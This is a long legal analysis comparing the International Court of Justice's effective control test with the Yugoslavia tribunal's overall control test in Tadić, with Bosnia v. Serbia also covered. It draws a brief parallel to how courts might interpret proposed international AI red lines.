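# Effective Control and Overall Control in International Courts, and What Their Disagreement Suggests for AI Red Lines

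## State responsibility, armed groups and courts without a common superior

Effective control and overall control are two tests in international law for deciding when a state is responsible for the conduct of an armed group outside its own forces. The International Court of Justice, which hears disputes between states, set out the effective control test in 1986, in a case Nicaragua brought against the United States. Under that test, the state must have controlled the specific operation in which the violation occurred. In 1999 the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which tried individuals, adopted a looser test in the case of Duško Tadić. Under its overall control test, a state need only finance or equip an organised armed group and help plan or coordinate the group's military activity. The International Court of Justice restated its own test in 2007, and neither test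 has replaced the other.

Suppose a state arms, trains and pays a militia that is fighting the government of a neighbouring country. The militia captures a group of enemy soldiers and shoots them. Nobody in the state's government ordered the shooting or knew of it until afterwards. A court must decide whether to attribute the killings to the state. The judges may agree on every fact about the state's support and still disagree about how much control a state must have over a militia before the militia's acts count as its own.

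### Attribution

Most lawyers start from the *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), written by the International Law Commission (ILC), a UN body of jurists that codifies international law. Under these ILC Articles, a state is responsible when conduct is attributable to it and breaches an international obligation that binds it at the time. The Articles cover only the general conditions of responsibility and leave the content of the obligations to treaties and to custom, the unwritten law that grows out of the general practice of states. The same rules of attribution therefore apply to a broken trade agreement and to a massacre. The Articles are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in December 2001, according to an editor's note to the ILC's *Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

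Attribution is the legal step of treating a person's or group's conduct as the conduct of a state. International law needs this step because a state can act only through people, so a rule has to settle whose acts count as the state's. The Commission was clear that attribution is a legal judgement and does not follow from cause and effect. In the militia case, the sponsor's ammunition may well have been a cause of the killing, but that alone does not make the killing the sponsor's act. A court that attributes conduct to a state must still decide whether the conduct broke one of the state's obligations.

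The simplest case is a state organ, meaning a person or body that is part of the state under its own law, such as its army. Under Article 4, "The conduct of any State organ shall be considered an act of that State". The rule covers parliaments, ministries and courts, and everyone from village officials to generals. Under Article 7, the state is responsible even when an organ disobeys orders, as long as the organ acts in its official capacity. The Commission illustrates this with the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, took him to the local barracks and shot him. Mexico was responsible whatever the officers' superiors had ordered, because the men had used their rank, and the means that came with it, to kill him. If the militia were a unit of the sponsor's army, the sponsor would be responsible for the prisoners' deaths even if it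 had forbidden the shooting in writing.

But the militia is not a unit of that army, and so a court turns to Article 8. This article concerns people outside the state's organs who are "in fact acting on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" a state, and the words "in carrying out the conduct" tie the relationship to the act in question. Nobody instructed the militia to shoot and nobody directed the shooting, which leaves control. The text of Article 8 contains no measure of it. A reader cannot tell from the words alone how tight the control must be, or whether it must extend to the single operation or only to the group as a whole. (A state can also take over an act after the event. Article 11 covers conduct that a state acknowledges and adopts as its own, so a sponsor that publicly claimed the killing would answer for it without any argument about control.)

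A state does not answer for everyone it supports, or for all of its citizens. The International Law Commission accepted that a rule could in theory attribute to a state the conduct of every person and company linked to it by nationality or residence. International law avoids such a rule partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation, and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The principle was already in place in 1923, when assassins on Greek territory murdered the chairman and several members of an international commission marking out the Greek-Albanian border. Jurists advising the Council of the League of Nations concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it has neglected to take reasonable measures to prevent it and to bring the criminals to justice.

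A state can therefore do wrong in connection with private violence even when the violence is not its own act. Varga (2020), in *Establishing state responsibility in the absence of effective government*, distinguishes attribution from complicity, where the state works together with a private actor, and from a duty to protect (which other writers call a duty to prevent), where the state's wrong is its own inaction. A sponsor that merely failed to stop the militia from shooting the prisoners has breached a duty of effort, whereas attribution would make the killings the state's own act.

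If the test for control is too strict, a government can fight through armed groups and disown them when they commit crimes, but if it is too loose, the government must answer for crimes it did not want and perhaps could not have stopped. Varga is concerned with places where government has collapsed, and there she finds a sharp mismatch between law built around public authorities and the private armed groups that hold power.

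### International and internal wars

A war crimes court asks the same question for a different reason. It must classify the conflict as international or internal, because the classification determines which war crimes rules apply. It does not need to decide whether the sponsoring state must pay compensation. A war between two states is international. A war between a government and a rebel militia is internal unless a foreign state sends its own troops against the government or controls the militia closely enough that the militia is fighting on its behalf. When a foreign state fights through a militia in this way, two states are at war even though only one of them has soldiers in the field.

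The rules at stake are mainly those on grave breaches, the most serious violations listed in each of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949. The Conventions protect the wounded and sick on land; the wounded, sick and shipwrecked at sea; prisoners of war; and civilians. *Security Council Resolution 827* (1993) set up the UN's Yugoslavia tribunal and approved its Statute. Article 2 of the Statute gave the judges power over grave breaches, including wilful killing, torture and the taking of civilian hostages. The victim must be someone the relevant Convention protects. Early in the Tadić case, the tribunal's Appeals Chamber added that a grave breach could occur only in an international conflict.

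Whether a defendant who shot prisoners committed a grave breach depends on his commanders' dealings with a foreign government, and he may have known nothing about them. To convict him of a grave breach, a prosecutor has to prove those dealings, and a lower threshold of control makes this easier.

Whether a conflict was internal or international had limited consequences at the Yugoslavia tribunal. Article 5 of its Statute covered crimes against humanity in any armed conflict, "whether international or internal in character", and the Appeals Chamber held that individuals could also be punished for serious violations in an internal war. A defendant acquitted of grave breaches therefore often still faced other charges. The classification mattered more at the Special Court for Sierra Leone. Its drafters had assumed an internal war and had given the court power over violations of the rules for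 internal wars, so defence lawyers had a reason to argue that the war was international, partly because Liberia controlled the rebels. The judges did not accept the argument.

### Which court decides what

Several courts could rule on different parts of the militia's case. The neighbouring government could take the sponsoring state to the International Court of Justice. Under Article 34 of the Court's Statute, only states may be parties, so the prisoners' families could not sue there and the militia's commander could not be a defendant. The Court also needs the states' consent. Article 36 gives it jurisdiction over cases that the parties refer to it, matters that treaties in force assign to it, and disputes between states that have each declared that they accept its jurisdiction. A sponsor that has not consented in any of these ways need not appear.

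The Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal for the "sole purpose of prosecuting persons" responsible for serious violations in the former Yugoslavia since 1991, and Article 6 of its Statute limited its jurisdiction to natural persons. It could try people who committed crimes, commanders who ordered them, and superiors who knew or had reason to know of them and took no reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. It could not give judgment against a state, and the resolution that created it left victims to seek compensation elsewhere.

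The International Criminal Court also tries individuals, but it is permanent and rests on a treaty, the United Nations' *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* (1998), which entered into force on 1 July 2002. The statute still distinguishes international from internal wars. The court has jurisdiction over some war crimes only when they are committed in an international war, so its judges also have to classify conflicts.

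The European Court of Human Rights hears claims that states have violated a single treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, so attribution can decide whether a claim exists at all. The International Law Commission cites two complaints from the 1970s about Swiss police who exercised powers in Liechtenstein, which had not yet joined the Convention. If the conduct was attributable only to Liechtenstein, no state had breached the Convention. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints, let the case go forward because the officers were exercising Swiss public authority under Swiss law. The European Court also uses the phrase "effective control", but usually to mean control over territory, which bears on the separate question of whether a state owes duties to people beyond its borders.

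None of these courts has authority over the others. The International Court of Justice is the principal judicial organ of the United Nations, but that does not make it a court of appeal for the rest. The Yugoslavia tribunal's Statute gave it primacy over national courts only. The International Court of Justice is not bound even by its own earlier judgments, because Article 59 of its Statute makes a decision binding only on the parties and only for that case. The Peace Palace Library explains this to mean that the common law doctrine of precedent does not apply. Article 38 of the same Statute lists judicial decisions only as a "subsidiary means" of determining the law.

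In practice, the Court's judgments carry weight beyond the parties they bind. Aloupi and Kleiner's *Document de travail N 4* quotes Judge Tanaka's comment that a judgment about the 1955 shooting down of an airliner bound only the parties but still had "tremendous influence" on the Court's later decisions. Judges on other courts also read its rulings closely. When the Yugoslavia tribunal considered the question of control in 1999, it had reasons to take the 1986 judgment seriously but no duty to follow it.

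The two courts also drew on the same body of law, so their rulings could truly conflict. Article 38 of its Statute directs the International Court of Justice to apply custom. In his report proposing the Yugoslavia tribunal, the UN Secretary-General wanted its judges to apply only those rules on the conduct of war that were beyond doubt customary. The rules of attribution are also largely custom, and the International Court of Justice has said so of the rule on state organs. If each court had applied a separate treaty with its own definition of control, their answers could have differed without either being wrong.

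### Fragmentation and AI red lines

Lawyers call the wider phenomenon fragmentation, meaning the growth of separate treaties and courts that may read the same rule of international law differently. *Fragmentation of international law*, the International Law Commission's guide to its work on the subject, describes a study group that began in 2002 under Bruno Simma, continued under Martti Koskenniemi and finished in 2006 with 42 conclusions. Early on, the group recommended giving judges a "toolbox" for dealing with conflicts between legal norms, which would help with interpretation but still leave each court to interpret the rules for itself.

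An AI red line is a prohibition on a specified AI behaviour or use, whether already law or only proposed. The World Economic Forum (2025) gives as examples unauthorised self-replication, breaking into computer systems and enabling the development of weapons of mass destruction. It includes both harmful uses of AI by people and harmful autonomous behaviour by AI systems. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which dates from the UN General Assembly of September 2025, asks governments for an international agreement with enforcement mechanisms by the end of 2026. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, describes it as a call for "categorical prohibitions" on what people may build AI systems to do or use them for. *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation*, published by CIVICUS Lens, describes a possible route to a binding treaty, in which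 a UN resolution or a joint statement by ministers would open negotiations. Little of this had happened by July 2026, when Global Partners Digital (2026), an advocacy group, was still urging governments to commit to red lines.

The dispute about militias matters here because an AI red line would probably have several interpreters with no common superior, and they could accept the same text but disagree about what a word such as "unauthorised" requires. Private companies build many of these AI systems, some of them with government money. When one of those systems crosses a red line, somebody will have to decide whether the government has also violated it.

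## Prosecutor v. Tadić (1999): the overall control test

The Yugoslavia tribunal considered the question of state control in the trial of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb local politician from the Prijedor district of north-western Bosnia. Serb forces attacked the town of Kozarac in May 1992, and that August Tadić became president of the Serb Democratic Party's local board there. According to the International Crimes Database's *The Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić*, some 800 civilians died in the attack, and Serb forces sent non-Serbs from the area to three prison camps, where they faced beatings, sexual assaults, torture and executions. Prosecutors accused Tadić of taking part in the attack and of beating and killing prisoners. The Institute for War & Peace Reporting's *Tadic Case* (1999) describes him as the first person since Nuremberg to stand trial for war crimes before an international criminal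 court.

The judges heard 125 witnesses and spent most of the trial deciding, incident by incident, whether Tadić had been in the camps or, as he claimed, elsewhere, for example on duty at a traffic checkpoint. The difficulty over relations between states came from 11 of the 31 charges, which accused him of grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

### The Yugoslav army's withdrawal

In its October 1995 ruling on Tadić's challenge to the tribunal's jurisdiction, the Appeals Chamber held that a grave breach requires an international conflict. (The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the decision in a teaching casebook as *ICTY, The Prosecutor v. Tadić, Appeals Chamber, Jurisdiction*; ICTY is the tribunal's abbreviation.) The victims also had to qualify for protection under the Fourth Geneva Convention, which protects civilians in the hands of a state of which they are not nationals.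 But Tadić and his victims arguably all had Bosnian nationality. Both conditions could therefore be met only if, in law, the Bosnian Serb forces who held the prisoners were fighting for a state other than Bosnia.

The prosecution could easily show that the conflict was international until 19 May 1992, because the Yugoslav People's Army (JNA) was fighting the Bosnian government on behalf of the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia (FRY), made up of Serbia and Montenegro. On 15 May the UN Security Council demanded that all outside interference in Bosnia stop, and four days later the JNA formally withdrew. It sent most of its non-Bosnian soldiers home and left the Bosnian Serbs behind with their equipment. The men who stayed became the Bosnian Serb army (VRS), and the rest became the FRY's new army.

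The attack on Kozarac began on 24 May, and the indictment covered events from about 23 May onwards. Every grave breaches charge therefore depended on whether the VRS was still, in law, fighting for the FRY after it had formally stopped being part of the FRY's army.

### The trial judgment and Judge McDonald's dissent

The majority, Judges Ninian Stephen and Lal Chand Vohrah, looked for guidance to the International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the contras, the rebels the United States supported in Nicaragua. They asked whether the FRY had sufficiently distanced itself from the VRS. In their view, even complete dependence by the VRS on the FRY was not enough, and the prosecution also had to show that the FRY had used the power this dependence gave it. They called this effective control and took it to mean command and control.

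The two judges in the majority accepted much of the prosecution's evidence. They found that the VRS relied almost completely on Yugoslav supplies for its offensives, that JNA officers who were not Bosnian Serbs had moved into equivalent posts in the VRS, and that the FRY kept paying officers' salaries. But they found no evidence that the FRY had ever directed the VRS's operations or had felt any need to. They concluded that the two armies, whose aims were largely complementary, had coordinated as allies. They would have wanted proof of orders from Belgrade that bypassed the VRS's own corps commander before attributing particular acts to the FRY.

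The majority therefore acquitted Tadić on all 11 grave breaches counts. According to the tribunal's press release on the verdict, ICTY's *Tadic case* (1997), the judges also acquitted him of nine murder counts for lack of evidence and convicted him on 11 counts of persecution and beatings. The prosecution had often charged the same incident under several headings. The judges believed the witnesses to the assaults on prisoners in a hangar at the Omarska camp and convicted him of cruel treatment and inhumane acts, but the grave breaches charges for the same assaults failed because the prosecution had not tied the VRS closely enough to Belgrade.

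The presiding judge, Gabrielle Kirk McDonald, agreed with the rest of the verdict but dissented on this point in an opinion published with the judgment (ICTY, 1997). She thought the evidence met even the majority's standard. She called the creation of the VRS a "legal fiction" because the army had a new name, main staff and insignia but the same commanders, weapons, suppliers, source of pay and objectives. One witness had testified that Tadić told him in mid-May, before the withdrawal, that Kozarac would be shelled. Judge McDonald inferred that the VRS was carrying out a plan the JNA had already made. She also questioned why the prosecution should have to prove fresh orders, since the FRY had handed over officers, men and equipment knowing that the VRS would finish the operation, and so had no need to exercise control more openly.

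Her other objection was that the majority had taken the wrong test from the 1986 judgment. As she read it, the International Court of Justice had first asked whether the contras were so dependent on the United States, and so controlled by it, that the law should treat them as its organ. The Court asked about effective control only after answering no, to decide whether the United States was responsible for particular violations. On this reading, a court deciding whether a whole army acts for a foreign state needs to find dependence and control, but not effective control of each operation.

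Judge McDonald would have limited the 1986 judgment to its own facts if she was wrong about that. The judges in that case were deciding whether a state owed compensation. The United States had not created the contras and was not trying to annex Nicaragua, whereas the FRY had created the VRS from its own army and wanted to annex parts of Bosnia.

### Paragraph 104

The prosecution appealed against the acquittals on six of the grave breaches counts. It argued that the 1986 judgment had no bearing on a criminal trial because it concerned state responsibility, whereas the tribunal was deciding an individual's guilt. It said that using the rules on state responsibility to decide whether an army was sufficiently linked to a foreign state would lead to absurd results. It proposed that the judges instead require a "demonstrable link" between the perpetrator and a party to the conflict. The defence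 replied that this test lacked legal authority and that nobody could say how strong the link had to be. It conceded that the VRS would meet the test.

In *Prosecutor v. Duško Tadić* (1999), the ICTY Appeals Chamber allowed the prosecution's appeal but rejected its argument for using one test to hold states responsible and a looser one to classify conflicts. If the Chamber had accepted that argument, the tribunal would not have disagreed with the International Court of Justice.

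The Chamber first looked to humanitarian law, the body of rules on the conduct of war, to decide when fighters act on behalf of a foreign state. The Third Geneva Convention, on prisoners of war, treats members of a militia as lawful combatants if, among other conditions, the militia "belongs" to a party to the conflict. The Chamber took this to imply a test of control, reasoning that after the Second World War states had accepted that a government could use irregular fighters only if it was prepared to answer for them. But the Convention does not define belonging, and the Red Cross's commentary on it was little help because it suggested that a tacit agreement could be enough. The Chamber therefore concluded, in paragraph 98, that humanitarian law has no criteria of its own for deciding when a group is under a state's control, so the judges would have to take them from the general law of state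 responsibility.

The conflict with the International Court of Justice depends on the Chamber's next holding, in paragraph 104. The Chamber held that the same preliminary question arises whether a court is deciding if a state must answer for a militia's crimes or if the militia's war is international. That question is when a person without official status acts as an organ of a state. Logically, the Chamber said, the conditions "must be the same" in both cases. It therefore could no longer set the 1986 judgment aside as a ruling on a different issue. It had to follow the judgment or explain why it was wrong, and any test it adopted to convict Tadić would also be a test for state responsibility.

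The Chamber cited no authority in that paragraph, and the step can be disputed. Classifying a conflict means looking at the relationship between a state and an armed group over months of fighting, while state responsibility attaches to particular wrongful acts, so a court might reasonably want stricter proof before finding a state responsible. On the other hand, it would be strange to hold that the VRS was fighting for the FRY, so that two states were at war, and then to hold that nothing the VRS did in that war was the FRY's conduct. The Chamber had already noted in paragraph 97 that classifying a conflict as international could expose a foreign state to responsibility for the crimes of groups acting for it.

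The Chamber then rejected Judge McDonald's reading of the 1986 judgment. It understood the International Court of Justice to have asked whether a person was formally an official of the United States and, if not, whether the United States had effective control, which the Chamber took to include specific instructions about the unlawful acts. It admitted that the key passage was unclear on whether it stated a separate test or spelled out an earlier one. The choice mattered because the VRS had been part of the JNA until days before the attack on Kozarac, which made it a much better candidate than the contras for treatment as an organ of a foreign state. Judge McDonald's reading would have let the Chamber convict Tadić while leaving the 1986 judgment intact. The Chamber instead read the judgment as requiring every group outside the formal structure of the state to meet the effective control test,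 and went on to attack that test as "exclusive and all-embracing".

### The argument from the logic of state responsibility

The Chamber objected to the effective control test partly as a matter of principle. It said the rules on attribution exist to stop states from acting through private individuals and then disowning them when they break international law. That purpose requires a state to control those individuals, but the Chamber saw no reason to set the threshold of control equally high in every situation.

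According to the Chamber, if a state hires someone to commit a crime abroad, such as kidnapping a foreign official or blowing up a power station, a court can attribute the crime to the state only with proof that the state gave specific instructions for it or publicly approved it afterwards. General authority over the person is not enough. The same rule applies to a loose crowd of people. The rule is different when the state gives a private person a lawful task and he does wrong while carrying it out. For example, if the authorities engage a private detective to protect a foreign diplomat and the detective badly mistreats the diplomat, the state is responsible because it asked the detective to do the job.

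Unlike all of these, an organised armed group has a chain of command, rules and outward symbols of authority, and a member normally does what the group's leaders expect of him. A state that controls the group as a whole therefore does not need to give orders to each member. The Chamber held that, for such a group, it is sufficient that the state has overall control of the group as a whole.

The Chamber added that the state must answer for the group's acts even when they go against the state's instructions. It relied on the rule that a state is responsible for its own officials when they disobey orders. Its main example was the 1926 Youmans case, in which a claims commission held Mexico responsible for soldiers who had been ordered to protect some Americans and instead joined the mob that killed them. The commission reasoned that soldiers who loot or injure people are always disobeying some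 rule, so a state that could plead disobedience would never be liable for them.

This is the most contestable part of the argument. A soldier is part of the state because its law makes him so, and the state can discipline or dismiss him. A militia under overall control has its own commander, who may have his own reasons for shooting prisoners. The Chamber acknowledged this legal difference but thought it should not affect the outcome, since otherwise states could disclaim responsibility by pointing to the absence of specific instructions. The danger of evasion is real and is a reason to have some rule about proxies, but it does not by itself determine how much control a court should require.

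### The argument from practice

The Chamber described its other ground as decisive. It held that courts and states had in practice attributed the acts of organised armed groups to states on less control than the 1986 judgment required, but had continued to require specific instructions for individuals and unorganised groups. It relied mainly on four cases in which, it said, the judges had not looked for specific instructions.

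In the Stephens case, a member of an irregular auxiliary to the Mexican army killed a US national during a civil war. The auxiliary had no uniforms or insignia. A joint US-Mexican claims commission nevertheless attributed the killing to Mexico without asking whether anyone had ordered it.

The Yeager case arose from the Iranian revolution. In February 1979, members of the Revolutionary Guards forced some Americans out of their house, kept them in a Hilton hotel for three days, searched them at the airport, and took their money. Iran told the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal that the men had no connection with the new government. The judges found that revolutionary committees had been acting as local security forces, and that the men who came to the house wore armbands indicating an association with the government. They held that Iran could not tolerate the men's exercise of governmental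 authority while denying responsibility for the wrongs they committed.

The Chamber also relied on Loizidou v. Turkey, in which the European Court of Human Rights held Turkey responsible in 1996 for preventing a woman from reaching her property in northern Cyprus. Turkey said this was the work of the separate administration there. The European Court thought it unnecessary to decide whether Turkey controlled that administration's policies in detail, because the Turkish army's presence gave Turkey "effective overall control" of that part of the island. The Chamber conceded that the case concerned control of a local administration, not of an armed group fighting abroad.

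The last of the four, Jorgić, was the closest on its facts. In September 1997 a Düsseldorf court, trying a Bosnian Serb for crimes in the same war, found that Belgrade had financed, organised and equipped the Bosnian Serb forces, and that their personnel, organisation and logistics remained closely tied to those of the JNA after its withdrawal. It therefore treated the conflict as international. Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld the judgment in April 1999 without addressing the point, which the Chamber took as implicit approval. But the German judges were classifying a conflict, so Jorgić is evidence about state responsibility only if one accepts the step in paragraph 104.

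The Chamber used other state practice to set the lower limit of its test. Several states had given bases, money or weapons to the Palestine Liberation Organization, the African National Congress and SWAPO, the Namibian independence movement. Other states, including those the movements were fighting, did not attribute the movements' acts to the states that supported them. The Chamber concluded that financial and even military assistance falls short of control. A state has overall control only if it equips and finances the group and coordinates or helps plan its military activity in general. It does not have to order particular crimes, choose the group's targets or plan all of its operations.

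As an example involving individuals and loosely organised groups, the Chamber cited the militants who occupied the United States embassy in Tehran in 1979. The International Court of Justice found no proof that Iran had instructed them to attack, so their acts were not initially Iran's, although Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy. The militants became agents of the state once Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities had endorsed the occupation. The Short case, like Yeager, concerned an American forced to leave revolutionary Iran. According to the Chamber, the armed men who ordered Short to leave did not form an organised group. The Claims Tribunal held that Iran was not responsible, because the men were not organs of Iran and Khomeini's anti-American speeches were too general to amount to an instruction.

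### The three tests

The Chamber ended with three tests, and the organisation of the people who acted determines which of them a court should apply.

| Who acted | What makes the act the state's | Cases the Chamber relied on |
|---|---|---|
| A private individual, or a group without military organisation | Specific instructions for the act, or the state's public approval of it afterwards | Tehran embassy, Short |
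| An organised armed group | Overall control: finance, training, equipment or operational support, plus a role in organising, coordinating or planning the group's military activity | Stephens, Yeager, Loizidou, Jorgić |
| A person who in fact works within the state's own structure | The person's actual behaviour as part of that structure, whether or not there were instructions | Kramer, Menten |

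The last test comes from trials for crimes of the Second World War. In the Kramer case of 1945, a British military court tried staff from the Belsen and Auschwitz concentration camps, along with several Polish inmates whom the administrators had given authority over other prisoners. The prosecutor argued that these inmates had identified themselves with the camp authorities and become as responsible as the SS, and the court convicted most of the civilians. In 1978, the Dutch Court of Cassation held that Pieter Menten, a Dutch citizen who never formally joined the German forces, could be regarded as a functionary of the enemy. He had served a German special unit in Poland as an interpreter, worn a German uniform, and been present when the unit killed civilians in 1941.

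The amount of evidence a court needs also depends on the circumstances. It needs "more extensive and compelling evidence" when the controlling state is not the one where the fighting takes place, as in Nicaragua (para. 138). That evidence must show that the state generally directed the group or helped plan its actions, as well as financing and equipping it. The Chamber required equally substantial evidence when the fighting is on the state's own territory but civil strife has weakened its authority.

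It may be easier to meet the threshold when the controlling state is a neighbour trying to enlarge its territory through the armed forces in question. The FRY fitted that description closely. One objection is that territorial ambitions give a state a reason to want control but do not prove that it has any. An extract in IRMCT's *Internal armed forces acting on behalf of a foreign power*, from the database of the tribunal's successor body, shows the Appeals Chamber going further in 2001 and accepting that a group could choose its own means and tactics and still be under overall control if it shared a common strategy with the controlling state.

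The Chamber did not apply its test to the contras. It cited the 1986 judgment to support the view that assistance alone is not enough. But by the Chamber's own summary, the case against the United States also included planning the contras' operations, and planning is what turns assistance into overall control.

### Applying the test to the Bosnian Serb army

The Appeals Chamber said it would rely on the trial judges' findings of fact, and that the judges had erred only in applying the wrong standard to those facts. It pointed to the JNA officers who moved into equivalent posts in the VRS and to the salaries the FRY kept paying VRS officers. The two armies had identical ranks and structures. The VRS's main staff was in regular contact with Belgrade, and parts of the FRY's army continued to fight alongside the VRS after 19 May. Operations the JNA had begun before that date, including the takeover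 of the Prijedor district, also continued.

The Chamber thought it wrong to look for orders from Belgrade that overrode the VRS's commanders, because the two armies shared the same military objectives and such orders would rarely have been necessary. It also criticised the trial majority for taking appearances at face value. The FRY had intended to hide its commanding role, and if a court gave too much weight to formal separation, other governments would learn that they could escape responsibility by reorganising their forces and declaring them independent.

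Lowering the standard was not enough to convict Tadić, because overall control still requires the state to have some part in planning or supervising military operations. The Chamber also had to find that the FRY had played that part, and the trial majority had found no evidence that the FRY ever directed the VRS's actual operations. The Chamber nevertheless said that the trial judges had not contested the FRY's direction and supervision of the VRS. In practice, it adopted Judge McDonald's view of the evidence, which is defensible but goes beyond applying a new legal test to agreed facts.

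That view of the evidence may also have made the new test unnecessary. The Chamber found that the two armies were not separate "in any genuine sense" and that the VRS remained under the command of the General Staff in Belgrade. An army commanded by another state's general staff would come close to meeting a far stricter test. Judge McDonald had already said much the same about the trial majority's version of effective control.

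The Chamber found further support in the Dayton-Paris peace agreement of 1995. The FRY and Republika Srpska, the Bosnian Serbs' self-declared state, sent a joint delegation of six to the talks, in which Slobodan Milošević, the president of Serbia, had the casting vote. The FRY's foreign minister signed Republika Srpska's undertaking to comply with the military part of the agreement. In August 1994, the FRY had broken off political and economic relations with Republika Srpska and closed the border to most goods, and the Chamber observed that Republika Srpska soon had little choice but to submit.

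These events came two and three years after the attack on Kozarac, and the Chamber accepted that the agreement did not directly prove who had controlled the VRS in 1992. The border closure is also ambiguous. It shows that Republika Srpska depended heavily on the FRY, which the trial majority had accepted, but also that Republika Srpska's leaders had been defying Belgrade, and a government does not usually need to cut off supplies to make an army it commands obey.

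### The outcome for Tadić

The Chamber concluded that the VRS had been under the FRY's overall control throughout 1992 and that the war remained international after 19 May. The victims' status followed from this finding, because the VRS had acted as an organ of the FRY and the Bosnian civilians it held were therefore in the hands of a foreign state. The Chamber added that this would be true even if everyone involved still had the old Yugoslav nationality. It reasoned that allegiance can matter more than formal citizenship in wars between ethnic groups, and that the victims neither owed allegiance to the FRY nor had its diplomatic protection.

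The Appeals Chamber unanimously convicted Tadić on the six grave breaches counts. It also convicted him on three counts for the killing of five men in the village of Jaskići. One of those three counts was a grave breach, so it too required an international conflict. The trial judges had not been satisfied that he had any part in the killings. The Appeals Chamber held that his armed group must have committed them and that he was responsible as a participant in a common criminal purpose.

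The overall control test added to Tadić's convictions, but his final sentence was the same length as his original one. According to the International Crimes Database, the tribunal sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 1997. In November 1999 a trial chamber gave him 25 years on the additional counts, and in January 2000 the Appeals Chamber reduced the sentence to 20. He served it in Germany and was granted early release in July 2008.

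### Judge Shahabuddeen's separate opinion

Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen, who presided over the appeal, agreed that the conflict was international. He wrote separately because he doubted that the Chamber had needed to challenge the 1986 judgment. The Fourth Geneva Convention applies to any armed conflict between two states that are parties to it, so in his view the issue was whether the FRY was using force against Bosnia through the VRS. He treated the FRY's responsibility for the VRS's crimes as a separate question, because a state can use force without violating humanitarian law, and proving a violation takes more evidence than proving a use of force.

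Judge Shahabuddeen thought that the International Court of Justice had already dealt with the use of force in 1986. It had declined to hold the United States responsible for the contras' violations of humanitarian law, but it had held that the United States used force against Nicaragua by arming and training the contras, although merely funding them would not have been a use of force. The FRY had established, trained, equipped and supplied the VRS, and had staffed it with senior officers. Judge Shahabuddeen considered this plainly a use of force by one state against another, and found the 1986 judgment "both right and adequate" on this point. In his view, the trial majority had set too high a threshold by requiring proof of command and control to decide whether a state was using force through a foreign army.

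One passage in the 1986 judgment seems to conflict with Judge Shahabuddeen's view, because the Court described the conflict between the contras and the Nicaraguan government as not international. He answered that the contras had been fighting on their own behalf as well as for the United States. He also noted that, in the same passage, the Court applied the rules for international conflicts to the actions of the United States itself.

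He did not claim that the 1986 judgment was beyond criticism. He suspected that the International Court of Justice had meant effective control to be flexible, so that control effective for one purpose might not be effective for another. He also saw some merit in the idea that a state which uses force through a group takes on a duty of due diligence to keep the group from committing crimes. But nobody had asked the tribunal to rule on the FRY's responsibility for the VRS's crimes, so he saw no need to pursue the point and reserved his position on the overall control test.

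Judge Shahabuddeen's approach would have avoided any conflict between the two courts, but it has two drawbacks. If arming and training rebels is a use of force, and a use of force makes a conflict international, a foreign state could turn a civil war into an international one with much less involvement than overall control requires. His approach also settles only whether two states were at war. A grave breach also requires that the victims be in the hands of a foreign state, which the Chamber established by finding that the VRS had acted as an organ of the FRY. A court that followed his approach would still need some test for connecting the VRS to the FRY for this requirement, though it could adopt one without deciding when states are responsible for the crimes of armed groups.

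## Bosnia v. Serbia (2007): the International Court of Justice keeps its test

The International Court of Justice had to respond to the Tadić judgment because Bosnia relied on it in a lawsuit about the same war. Bosnia had sued the FRY in March 1993, two months before the Security Council created the Yugoslavia tribunal, and the court decided the case almost fourteen years later in *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime of Genocide* (2007). The judges kept the effective control test and held that Serbia had not committed genocide but had broken international law by failing to prevent one. Morgan-Foster and Savoie (2007), in *World Court finds Serbia Responsible for Breaches of Genocide Convention*, describe the case as the first in which one country sued another for breaching the Genocide Convention.

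The judgment is against Serbia alone. The FRY renamed itself Serbia and Montenegro in 2003, and Montenegro became independent in June 2006, after the hearings had closed. The Court found that Montenegro did not continue the old state's legal identity and had not consented to take part.

### Jurisdiction over genocide alone

Bosnia's application accused the FRY of genocide, of violating the Geneva Conventions and the ban on the use of force, and of recruiting, arming, financing and directing armed groups inside Bosnia. But in 1996 the Court rejected every basis for jurisdiction that Bosnia had offered except Article IX of the Genocide Convention. That article lets a party to the treaty bring the Court a dispute about how to interpret or apply it, including a dispute about a state's responsibility for genocide. The Court therefore could not decide whether Serbia had violated the laws of war.

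This also restricted how the Court could use the evidence of Belgrade's support for the VRS. It could not hold that arming and training the VRS was an unlawful use of force, though it had held this about the contras in 1986. That support mattered only if it made Serbia responsible under the Genocide Convention.

Serbia contested even this much jurisdiction. In 2000 a new government in Belgrade had given up the country's claim to continue the old Yugoslavia's membership of the United Nations, and the country joined as a new member. Serbia then argued that it had not been a member in 1993 and so could not have been a party to a case before the Court. The Court had accepted a very similar argument in 2004, when it dismissed cases that Serbia and Montenegro had brought against NATO states. In 2007 the Court held that its 1996 ruling on jurisdiction was final and neither side could reopen it.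 According to Morgan-Foster and Savoie, five judges disagreed because nobody had raised the question of access to the Court in 1996.

Serbia also argued that the Convention obliges states only to prevent and punish genocide by individuals. No article expressly forbids a state to commit genocide. The International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) calls it paradoxical that states should have to prevent genocide yet be free to commit it through their own organs, or through people they control firmly enough that those people's acts are attributed to the state. The Convention has no rules of its own on attribution, so the Court applied the general ones.

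The Court also set a demanding standard of proof. Bosnia proposed the balance of probabilities and Serbia proposed proof beyond reasonable doubt, but the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence, both that genocide had occurred and that it was attributable to Serbia.

### The finding of genocide at Srebrenica

Under the Convention, genocide means killing members of a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, or harming them in certain other ways, with intent to destroy the group in whole or in part. The Court accepted that Serb forces had killed and abused Bosnian Muslims on a large scale in many parts of the country. It relied on the tribunal's findings in the Tadić trial for the beatings and torture at Omarska. But outside Srebrenica it found no proof of intent to destroy the group.

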